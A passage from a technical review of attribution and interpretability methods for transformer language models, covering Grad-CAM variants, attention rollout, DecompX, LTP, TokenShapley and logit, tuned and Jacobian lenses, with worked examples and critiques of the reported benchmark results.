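| Grad-CAM, embedding layer | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | – | – |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
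| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 9 | – | – | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| LIME | – | – | 0.851 | 0.792 |
| Shapley values | – | – | 0.905 | 0.567 |

On SST-2, using layer 7 instead of the embeddings more than doubles the advantage over a random order in both tests. The comparison with integrated gradients is less informative because the integrated gradients scores came from a larger model, RoBERTa-large. Hou and Castanon did not test any output-only method on SST-2.

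On AG News, Shapley values won both tests. The margin was small for revealing, but for hiding, Shapley values beat the random order by 0.274, while layer 6 beat it by 0.102. Shapley values take much more computation. This version adds tokens one at a time in 25 random orders, so a 50-token article takes about 1,250 runs of the model, while Decoded Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass. But beating layer 6 doesn't require that much computation, since integrated gradients also did it with only 25 steps. LIME did poorly, but it used only 25 altered versions of each text, compared with 5,000 in Ventura and colleagues' experiments.

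Hou and Castanon reply that methods like these, which alter the text and observe how the prediction changes, are "essentially optimized to do well in the Hiding Game". They add that masking tokens important to sentence structure may produce unnatural inputs, which would favour the competing methods. Both objections are reasonable, but they also weaken the SST-2 result, which comes from the same test.

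Irrelevant signals in the early layers are one possible explanation for the success of the middle layers. Another is that the middle layers may be a compromise between two problems. Scoring at the embeddings treats all 12 layers as linear, while scoring at layer 7 does so for only the five layers after it. Scoring at the last layer minimizes this problem, but only the classification token has a nonzero gradient there, so the whole explanation depends on how the word-prediction head decodes that one vector.

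### Important words that classes share

Hou and Castanon also checked whether different classes shared important words. For each predicted class, they added up each token's scores over all texts, gave more weight to tokens that are rare in Wikipedia, and listed the top 50. On SST-2, the layer 7 lists for positive and negative shared no tokens, while the lists from integrated gradients shared five, including "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious". On AG News, the layer 6 lists for world news and sport shared no tokens, while the lists from Shapley values shared 20, including "Tuesday", "Reuters" and "yesterday". For world news and business, the layer 6 lists shared six tokens and the Shapley lists shared 16.

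Word lists that share few words across classes are easier to read, but the small overlap is not evidence that they are faithful. If the classifier uses "Reuters" to recognise several kinds of news, a faithful method should list it under each of them. The ReLU also removes evidence against a class. When "dumb" occurs in a review that the model still classifies as positive, it probably lowers the positive logit, so Decoded Grad-CAM gives it a score of zero. A method that scores words by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, would list "dumb" under both classes.

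### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

Hou and Castanon chose layers 7 and 6 because they had the best scores on the same texts used to report the results. Picking the best of 13 candidates this way exaggerates its advantage, but probably not by much here. With 872 sentences, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1.4 percentage points, and layer 7 beats the embeddings by 7 points on revealing and 10 on hiding. Layers 5, 6 and 8 also beat the embeddings.

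The bigger difficulty is choosing a layer for a new task. Layer 7 was best on SST-2 but was not one of the three that Hou and Castanon highlighted for AG News. They also tried the mapping with a simpler gradient score, and the AG News results show how much one layer can matter.

| Simple gradient, AG News | Revealing | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 0.883 | 0.765 |
| Layer 5 | 0.866 | 0.762 |
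| Layer 6 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Layer 7 | 0.847 | 0.774 |

Choosing layer 7 based on the SST-2 results would have worked worse here than staying at the embeddings. Layer 6 would have been a good choice on both datasets, though two datasets and one model are too few to make it a rule. A fairer procedure would choose the layer on one set of texts and report its scores on another. That would add many model runs for each new classifier. It would also require labelled texts if the tests measure accuracy, although Hou and Castanon count not needing labels among the method's strengths. Tests that check whether the model keeps its original prediction would not need labels.

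### Choosing a layer in advance

For generative models, *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses the output head to score input words, but always at the final layer, on the grounds that the predictions of earlier layers gradually converge to those of the last. This avoids applying the head to a layer it was not trained for, but gives up the possible advantages of a middle layer.

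*Adaptive GoGI-Skip* (Zhuang, 2025) aims to shorten a model's written reasoning by removing tokens that matter little to the answer. It chooses a layer by averaging each layer's gradient sizes over sample texts and taking the latest clear peak, which is layer 23 of 34 in Gemma3-4B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. No single relative depth suited every model. In preliminary experiments, layers with large gradients gave similar results and layers with almost none did worse, which suggests that the exact choice matters less than it did on AG News. However, the models also received further training on the shortened texts, which may have masked differences between layers.

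The layer can also vary from token to token. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) computes the same product of gradient and hidden state at layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B and selects the layer with the highest total for each token. It uses the selected hidden states to train a sparse autoencoder rather than to score words. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on one fixed layer, at about three quarters of the model's depth. Selecting layers by the model's own top prediction worked as well as using the true next word, so the method needs no labels. *ScopeSAE* standardises each token's totals across layers to stop layers with large gradients from dominating. But subtracting the same mean from every total and dividing by the same standard deviation can't change which total is highest, so the selection is still biased towards those layers.

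Research on machine translation provides some independent support for hidden-layer scores. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) gave attributions from one translation model to a second model as guidance and measured how much the second model's translations improved. Gradient times hidden state at a layer was among the three most helpful methods, ahead of integrated gradients. The attributions were computed for the reference translation, so they may have helped partly by revealing information about it.

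*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to using a single layer. Its method, MIST, also shortens written reasoning, but it combines gradient-based scores from all layers and gives more weight to layers whose updates push towards the correct answer. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, using only the penultimate layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how much text was kept. Weighting all layers equally lowered accuracy by amounts in the same range, so combining layers also requires a good way to weight them. MIST outperformed Zhuang's gradient score too, but Zhao and colleagues computed that score near the end of the model instead of at the layers Zhuang had selected. None of these comparisons tests MIST against a well-chosen middle layer.

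## From GlobEnc to Layer-wise Target Propagation: following each word's contribution through every layer

Decoded Grad-CAM starts from one layer and has to estimate how earlier layers mixed information from different words. Another family of methods tracks this mixing through every layer, from the embeddings to the prediction.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema introduced the earliest of these methods, attention rollout, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It uses only attention weights. For each layer, it averages the table of attention weights A with the identity matrix I, which stands for what the residual stream carries forward unchanged at each position:

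Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

It then multiplies the tables of successive layers together. Suppose a model with two layers and one attention head per layer reads "gorgeous movie". Each cell below gives the weight on "gorgeous", then the weight on "movie".

| Position | Layer 1 attention | Layer 1 after averaging | Layer 2 attention | Layer 2 after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
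| "movie" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

Information from "gorgeous" can reach the final vector at "movie" by two routes. It can stay in place in layer 1 and move to "movie" in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or move to "movie" in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Rollout adds the two and gives "gorgeous" 0.36. The raw attention of layer 2 would give it only 0.2, because it leaves out the information that moved in layer 1.

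Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with occlusion scores and input gradients better than raw attention did. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that they compared rollout only with raw attention, and judged both only against scores from the same BERT network, with no independent benchmark.

Like raw attention, rollout also ignores the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. It ignores their direction too. If the two routes delivered opposite vectors, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), "gorgeous" would contribute nothing in total, but rollout would still give it 0.36. Rollout also assumes that the residual stream always supplies half of the result. It skips the feed-forward networks and the output head, so its scores are the same whether a user asks about "positive" or "negative".

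### GlobEnc and ALTI

Two methods from 2022 replaced the attention weights with measurements of vectors. For one layer, the attention output at position i is a sum with one vector for each position j that it reads:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ W + b

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, W is the head's learned transformation and b is a constant vector called the bias. With several heads, the sum also runs over the heads. GlobEnc includes the layer's residual connections and normalisation steps in each of these vectors, then takes the vector's length as the contribution of position j. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an extension of *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, which covered only the attention block.

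A vector's length is a misleading measure of its contribution when vectors cancel. Suppose three words contribute (3, 0), (1, 4) and (0, −4), which add up to (4, 0). The first vector is the shortest, but it supplies most of the sum because the other two largely cancel. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà proposed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), instead measures how close each vector is to the sum by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates. The distances here are 1, 7 and 8, so the first word gets the highest score.

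GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each vector to a single number and pass these numbers to rollout. They can handle cancellation within one layer better than attention weights, but they can't detect when two routes through different layers cancel.

### DecompX: one vector for every word

Modarressi and colleagues keep the vectors. They divide every hidden state into one part for each input word k:

hᵢ(l) = Σₖ cᵢₖ(l)

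Before the first layer, the hidden state at "gorgeous" consists entirely of the part for "gorgeous". DecompX then passes the parts through each step of each layer without merging them:

1. **Attention.** The part of the output at position i that comes from word k is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ cⱼₖ W, summed over the heads. DecompX takes the attention weights from the ordinary run of the model.
2. **Biases.** The model adds the same bias vector whatever the words are. DecompX shares it out in proportion to |b · aᵢₖ|, where aᵢₖ is word k's part of the output, so longer and better aligned parts get more of it.
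3. **Normalisation.** DecompX subtracts each part's own mean, but divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector. The parts still add up to the model's result.
4. **Feed-forward network.** If a neuron receives the total input u and outputs f(u), a word that supplied uₖ of the input gets f(u)/u × uₖ of the output.
5. **Residual connections.** DecompX adds each word's new part to its old one.

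After the last layer, the parts at the classification token go through the output head in the same way. The logit for class c is then a sum of one signed number per word:

y_c = Σₖ y_cₖ

A positive number means the word counted towards the class, and a negative number means it counted against the class. If the two routes from "gorgeous" deliver (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the word's part is correctly (0, 0).

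Modarressi and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base models fine-tuned for four tasks. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with mask tokens, at a range of masking percentages, and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Entailment (MNLI) | Question answering (QNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
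| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The reverse test, which masks the least important tokens, gave a similar result. When only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest were kept, accuracy on film reviews fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. It fell by 7.34 points with the best competing vector-based method and by 15.6 points with the best gradient-based method.

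Some of this advantage comes from the signs of the scores. The researchers scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, so none of the other methods in the table could distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. Masking a highly ranked word that counts against the class would raise the class's probability instead of lowering it. Integrated gradients with signed scores would have been a fairer comparison. Modarressi and colleagues also left out LIME and SHAP, citing earlier evidence that such methods are slow and unreliable. Their results therefore don't show whether tracking every layer works better than using only the output.

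### Which components matter

Modarressi and colleagues also removed parts of DecompX one at a time. Removing the output head worsened the test results most, followed by removing the feed-forward networks. Removing the biases made little difference to the results but gave the separator token implausibly large scores.

The result for the output head needs careful interpretation because DecompX has no class scores without the head. The researchers instead used the lengths of the final vectors, which lose both the sign and the class. One entailment example shows what the head adds. GlobEnc and ALTI gave high scores to the words "or bolted", which mattered for the label "contradiction" but not for the predicted label.

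To test the value of keeping vectors separate, the DecompX paper compared DecompX without its output head to a version of GlobEnc that includes feed-forward networks. The main remaining difference is that DecompX carries vectors through the layers, while GlobEnc reduces them to lengths and uses rollout. DecompX worked clearly better, even without its feed-forward and bias steps. Since both methods use all 12 layers, this is good evidence that how a method combines layers matters.

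These scores now have a use outside explanation. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts for Llama 3 by keeping the tokens that GlobEnc or DecompX ranks highest. With half the tokens, Llama 3 8B classified texts with 92.1% accuracy using GlobEnc's selection and 86.8% using DecompX's, compared with 94.9% for the full prompt. On mathematical reasoning, with 80% of the tokens, DecompX did better than GlobEnc (65.2% versus 50.0%), though the full prompt reached 78.6%. But the scores come from a small BERT model, so while they show which words Llama can do without, they don't show which words it used.

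### Next-word prediction

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, apply the same idea to models that predict the next word. They also carry one vector per input token through all the layers, but collect the biases in a vector of their own instead of sharing them among the tokens. The vector of final logits becomes

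z = Σₖ zₖ + b

where zₖ is the contribution of token k to the logits of all the words in the vocabulary. They subtract zₖ, apply the softmax function again and measure how much less likely the next word becomes:

ΔLP = log₂ P(word | z) − log₂ P(word | z − zₖ)

Suppose "positive" and "negative" are the only possible next words, and "positive" leads by 1.27, which gives it a probability of 0.78. If "gorgeous" contributed 0.90 to that lead, subtracting its contribution leaves a lead of 0.37 and a probability of 0.59. ΔLP is log₂(0.78/0.59), or 0.40 bits. The scores of several target tokens can be added, so ΔLP also works for words that the tokenizer splits.

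The calculation needs only one run of the model. It leaves "gorgeous" in place, which avoids unnatural text, and keeps the attention weights, the normalisation and the neurons' slopes at their values from that run. The result shows how much of the logit passed through the vectors that started at "gorgeous", which may differ from how much the logit would change if the word were deleted.

Oh and Schuler used ΔLP to study which earlier words OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, relied on most. How often two words occur together best predicted a high score, as with "wedding" and "groom". Grammatical relations came next, and references to the same person or thing added little. The highest-scoring words in the same sentence matched grammatical relations 56% of the time, compared with 29% for random words. For personal pronouns, the word with the highest ΔLP belonged to an earlier mention of the same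 entity in only 27% of cases. A simple rule that chose the most recent pronoun found an earlier mention in 37%.

These are findings about the model only if ΔLP is faithful, and Oh and Schuler did not check this with a deletion test. They found that ΔLP correlates weakly with attention weights and gradients. They take this to mean that ΔLP measures something new, but a poor measure would also correlate weakly with the others.

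### Exact sums, different scores

Oh and Schuler call their decomposition exact, and it is in the sense that its parts add up to the model's actual hidden state. The same is true of DecompX. But a total can be divided in many ways at a nonlinear step, and the two methods divide it differently.

A neuron with the activation function GELU, which BERT uses, might receive 1.5 from "gorgeous" and −0.5 from "movie", giving a total input of 1 and an output of 0.841. DecompX multiplies each input by 0.841, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (1, 0.841) on the GELU curve. Oh and Schuler instead use the slope of the tangent at that point, 1.083, and add the tangent's intercept to the biases.

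| Rule | "gorgeous" | "movie" | Not assigned to either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin (DecompX) | 1.262 | −0.421 | 0 |
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | 1.625 | −0.542 | −0.242 |
| Remove one input and recompute | 0.996 | −0.559 | 0.404 |

Every row adds up to 0.841, so we can't use the sum to tell which row is right. The differences are modest for one neuron, but a deep model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the errors may not cancel.

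Switched-off neurons cause a worse problem. If one word contributes 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −3, the neuron outputs 0, and both rules assign 0 to both words. Without the second word, the neuron would have output 2, but neither rule records that this word reduced the output to 0.

Attention raises the same difficulty, because both methods treat the attention weights as fixed. A word can influence a prediction by changing a head's attention weights, without contributing much information of its own. In "not good", part of the effect of "not" may work this way, and its score would not include that part.

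### Information Flow Routes, AttnLRP and DePass

Decomposition also takes a lot of memory and computation for long texts. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, every position needs a vector for each token up to that point, or about half a million vectors per layer. Later methods for large generative models deal with this in different ways.

Ferrando and Voita's Information Flow Routes (2024) represents a prediction as a graph. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the graph's nodes as the model's token states and components, and its attributions as routes between them. Like GlobEnc and ALTI, Information Flow Routes measures how strongly the positions mix. AttnLRP (2024), by Achtibat and colleagues, works in the other direction. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each step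 until it reaches the words. AttnLRP mainly adds rules for attention.

DePass (2025), by Hong and colleagues, is closest to DecompX. It freezes the activations from an ordinary run, then sends separate vectors for input tokens or internal components, such as attention heads, through the frozen model. When it tracks thousands of tokens or components, it has to process them in batches, so the running time grows with the number tracked.

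### Sending the answer backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by propagating a vector for the answer backwards through the layers, instead of propagating each word's contribution forwards. The method, LTP, starts with the answer word's row of the unembedding matrix. The dot product of this vector t with the last hidden state is the answer's logit, apart from the final normalisation. LTP then moves back through the layers, finding at each step the vector t′ that would give the same score if applied one layer earlier.

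For a linear layer the two directions give identical results. Suppose that a layer changes h to h + Mh. Then

t · (h + Mh) = (t + Mᵀt) · h

With h = (1, 2), a layer that adds (2, 0) to it, and t = (1, −1), the score after the layer is (3, 2) · (1, −1) = 1. If M copies the second number into the first, the backward step turns t into t′ = (1, 0), and (1, 2) · (1, 0) is also 1. When LTP reaches the embeddings, the score of token i is

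score(i) = xᵢ · tᵢ

where xᵢ is the token's embedding and tᵢ the target vector that has arrived at its position. One forward and one backward pass are enough for all tokens, and for all attention heads and neurons as well. On the reading-comprehension questions described below, LTP took 129 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, and DePass took 5,452.

LTP also credits words for their influence on gates and attention weights. A neuron in a Llama model multiplies a gate by a content value, and both depend on the input. If a gate of 2 and a content value of 3 produce 6, giving each factor credit for the whole product would count it twice, so LTP gives half to each. In attention, it gives half to the vectors that a head moves and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that determine how much the head draws from each position.

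LTP judges whether attending to a position helped by comparing that position's effect on the answer's logit with the head's weighted average. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two positions whose vectors would raise the logit by 5 and 0. The average is 3, so the first position gets 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2 and the second gets 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2. LTP then gives positive credit to whatever raised the attention weight on the first position.

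Jantsch and colleagues varied these proportions on film reviews. On the measure described below, LTP scored 27.4 with the content paths alone, 6.5 with the steering paths alone and 38.3 with equal shares. So ignoring where attention comes from, as DecompX does, seems to lose useful information.

The rules are still approximations. LTP assumes that the effects of different factors add up, so it may fail where components interact strongly. It explains the answer's logit rather than its probability, so it misses words that help by making rival answers less likely. Its scores don't add up to the logit, because the softmax rule loses a little in every layer. The normalised error was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. LTP may therefore rank words well, but its scores aren't percentages of the answer.

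### The comparison on Llama 3.1

Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with nine other ways of ranking tokens, including random order, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used three kinds of text:

- Known 1000 consists of factual sentences to complete, and they kept those that the model completed correctly.
- SQuAD v2.0 supplies questions about a passage, with answers of one or two words.
- IMDb supplies 1,000 short film reviews to classify.

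In a version of the deletion test, they replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. They then repeated the test, keeping only the top-ranked tokens. The total below is the area under the second test's probability curve minus the area under the first's, and higher is better.

| Method | Layers it uses | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
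|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | Last | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | All | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | All | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | All, through backpropagation | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | All, through backpropagation | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | All, through backpropagation | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
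| Information Flow Routes | All | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| DePass | All | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | All | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Comparing the two simple attention scores is the cleanest test of the last layer against all layers. Both use the attention from the final position to each token, and they differ only in whether they average it over layers. Averaging improved results by 12 points on SQuAD and made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

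The same comparison on other models gives similar results. On SQuAD, mean attention scored higher than last-layer attention for all four models tested, by 33 points on Qwen3-4B but only 2 on Mistral 7B. On Known 1000, the last layer did slightly better for four of the five models in this comparison. On film reviews, the two tied on Llama 3.1, but on Llama 2 mean attention scored 31.85 and last-layer attention 1.13. Earlier layers can therefore contain useful evidence about which words mattered, especially when the model has to find an answer in a passage, but the last layer's attention is sometimes just as good.

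Rollout and Information Flow Routes use all layers but did worse than last-layer attention on every task. One weakness of Rollout is that in next-word models like Llama, weight can only move towards the start of the text, so tokens may rank high because they come early. For example, if every position gives 10% of its attention to the first token in each of 32 layers, the averaging step halves this to 5%, and the first token ends up with 1 − 0.95³² = 81% of the total.

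LTP's lead over last-layer attention may also have causes other than the number of layers. LTP's scores are signed and specific to the answer being explained, while attention weights are the same for every possible answer. LTP also includes the feed-forward networks and multiplies by the token's embedding, which the test sets to zero. Gradient × input shares all these properties and uses every layer too, but it scored only 29.15 on SQuAD and 1.69 on IMDb. Both methods multiply an embedding by a vector propagated backwards through the whole model. They differ in how they treat the nonlinear steps, and on these tasks that difference mattered more than the choice between one layer and all of them.

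Jantsch and colleagues write that other models reproduce the same ordering, but their tables contain exceptions. DePass beat LTP on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B (20.50 versus 15.83), and mean attention beat LTP on IMDb with Llama 2 (31.85 versus 26.32). Even on Llama 3.1, zeroing the words that last-layer attention ranked highest did slightly more damage on Known 1000 than zeroing LTP's top-ranked words, so LTP's advantage there came from the words it kept.

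Zeroed embeddings are also unnatural inputs. As a separate check, the researchers compared LTP's scores for attention heads with results from activation patching, which involves overwriting one component at a time and observing the output. On 200 sentences in which the model has to work out who received something, the correlation across all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. This supports the way LTP traces effects through the layers, but it is weaker evidence for the word scores.

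The table includes no method that uses only the model's output, such as occlusion, so the comparison can't show that access to hidden states makes an explanation more faithful. Occlusion would have been easy to add because the test already removes tokens.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

Yuan and colleagues compared ReAGent, an output-only method, with methods that use the model's internals. They tested them on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. ReAGent repeatedly replaces groups of input tokens and observes the predictions. When the researchers ranked image and text tokens together and restored them in order, ReAGent scored between 0.37 and 0.38 on all six benchmarks, where higher is better. Every method that used the model's internals scored at least 0.46. AttnLRP did better than Information Flow Routes on five benchmarks, and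 Information Flow Routes did at least as well as rollout in the deletion test on all six, the opposite of their order on Llama 3.1.

This is evidence for using internal information, but it comes from a comparison with only one output-only method. Random replacement also works poorly when an image adds hundreds of tokens and the number of runs is limited.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, had the best scores. It measures how strongly each token contributes to each later token, averages this over the layers, and then adds up all routes through the written reasoning. If W holds the direct contributions and γ sets how much longer routes count, the total is

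R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

An image patch may influence the answer indirectly, by influencing the word "badge" in the reasoning. Without these indirect routes, VTRACE's average score fell from 0.610 to 0.470, and it scored below AttnLRP on every benchmark. For models that reason in writing, tracing influence between tokens may matter as much as tracing it between layers.

### TokenShapley: one vector per position

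Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed *TokenShapley* to find the source of a particular word in an answer, such as a date copied from a document. It does this without following anything through the layers. For each token in the document, they store the token and a hidden-layer vector for the text leading up to it. When the model writes "1998", they find the stored vectors most similar to the vector for the answer text before "1998". A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the token that followed the closest match, and each document token's Shapley value measures its contribution to making that prediction correct.

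Suppose the document offers three candidates which, from most to least similar, are followed by "1998", "2004" and "1998" again. The classifier is right whenever the most similar available candidate is followed by "1998". Averaged over all orders in which the candidates could be added, the first contributes 5/6, the second −1/6 and the third 1/3, which add up to 1. The classifier is simple enough that these values can be computed exactly and quickly, without the sampling that SHAP needs.

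The values are exact for the classifier, though, not for the language model. A passage can also get positive credit only if it contains the same token as the answer, so a passage that led the model to its answer using different words gets none. The vectors the method reads may come from a separate embedding model rather than the language model. In estimating storage, Xiao and colleagues assume 768 numbers per vector, as in BERT-base, while the hidden states of Llama 3 8B have 4,096.

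With Llama 3, TokenShapley found the passage that human annotators had marked as the source for 92.5% of the answers in one dataset and 82.2% in another, compared with 83.9% and 70.8% for simply matching hidden states. It is useful for checking facts because it finds passages that support the answer, but these results don't show that the model relied on those passages.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared TokenShapley with three methods that remove parts of the context and observe the output. ContextCite fits a linear model to the results of random removals, much as LIME does. AttriBoT approximates occlusion, and TracLLM combines occlusion with a search through long texts. The table shows how far the log-probability of Qwen3-32B's response fell when the researchers removed the highest-ranked part of the context.

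| Method | TyDiQA | HotpotQA | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 40.89 | 26.51 | 55.90 |
| AttriBoT | 41.05 | 27.02 | 64.02 |
| TracLLM | 19.62 | 25.79 | 49.12 |
| TokenShapley | 6.46 | 1.24 | 14.48 |

The output-only methods score clearly higher, but the test measures the same change in probability that they use to produce their explanations. Trinh and colleagues therefore also measured whether the model answered cybersecurity questions correctly. When Qwen3-32B was given only the passage that TokenShapley ranked first, it recovered 62% of the benefit of the full context. That is about as good as two of the three output-only methods, ContextCite (57%) and AttriBoT (56%), but the third, TracLLM, reached 86%. Removing the top passage made little difference in most cases, because other passages contained the same information.

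What a model already knows also affects the two kinds of method differently. After Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned the models on documents that contained some of the same facts as the context, the scores of the three output-only methods fell, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. The researchers treat the drop as a failure, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. For someone who wants to know whether the model needed the passage, though, the lower score is correct, because the model could now answer without it. A hidden-state score that stays the same doesn't reflect this change in how the model reached its answer.

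## Logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses: reading predictions from intermediate layers

Most of the methods covered so far score words in the input, so they can't show an intermediate step that the model worked out. For example, a model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has probably identified the animal as a spider, but the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Word scores could highlight "legs" and "webs" without showing that the model had identified a spider.

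A lens converts the hidden state at one position and layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top tokens serve as a description of that state. Applying the lens at every layer shows how a prediction develops.

### Three lenses

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output head to an intermediate hidden state h as if it were the last one:

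logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. As in Decoded Grad-CAM, this works well only if the chosen layer represents words in much the same way as the last layer does.

The tuned lens, from 2023, tries to correct for differences between layers. It learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

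Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also uses one matrix per layer, but the researchers calculate this matrix from the model's internal sensitivities instead of fitting it to the model's outputs:

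J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much each number in the final hidden state at position t′ would change for a tiny change in each number of the intermediate hidden state at position t. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, over all positions t, and over every t′ from t onwards. The J-lens therefore covers words the model might produce later as well as the next one. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of their experiments, they stop at the penultimate layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

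An invented example shows how the lenses can disagree about the spider prompt. Suppose hidden states have only three numbers, which the output head uses directly as the scores for "spider", "8" and "general". A middle layer stores the idea of a spider in the third number, giving the hidden state (0, 0, 2).

The logit lens decodes this state directly and returns "general". In the tuned lens's training texts, the model usually went on to predict "8" from such a state, so the tuned lens learned to turn the third number into a high score for "8".

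For the J-lens, suppose we average over four texts. In the spider prompt, raising the third number by 1 raises the final score of "8" by 0.8 and that of "spider" by 0.2. In the other three texts, where the model goes on to name the animal, the same increase raises only the score of "spider", by 0.8, 1 and 1. The averages are 0.2 for "8" and 0.75 for "spider". Multiplying them by 2 gives the scores below.

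| Lens | "spider" | "8" | "general" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuned | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Jacobian | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Averaging across texts matters because the same concept affects a model's output differently in different texts. A representation of a spider leads to "8" in a question about legs and to "web" in a question about homes, but in many contexts it makes the word "spider" more likely.

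### What the lenses find

Gurnee and colleagues show real readings from all three lenses for a similar prompt, where the model has to work out "Mars" before answering "red". They number layers by percentage depth, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.

| Lens | Top readings, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
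| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens skips the middle step because it is trained to predict the model's final output. On the researchers' example prompts, words like "Mars" sometimes appear further down its list, below likely answers. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens extracts even less information about the text. Its matrix A has almost no effect there, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from b, which is the same for every input.

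*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from experts whom Anthropic invited. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains that a fitted map captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including the results of later computation. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off much of that computation, so it stays closer to what the hidden state contains now.

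To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known middle steps, such as the result of the first operation in a sum. They counted how often each lens ranked the middle step near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, but it beat the logit lens only modestly on two of them, including the multi-step factual questions. The tuned lens did worst overall. On two sets it almost never ranked the middle step near the top, but there the researchers read the hidden state just before a full stop or a line break, a poor place for a lens that predicts the next token.

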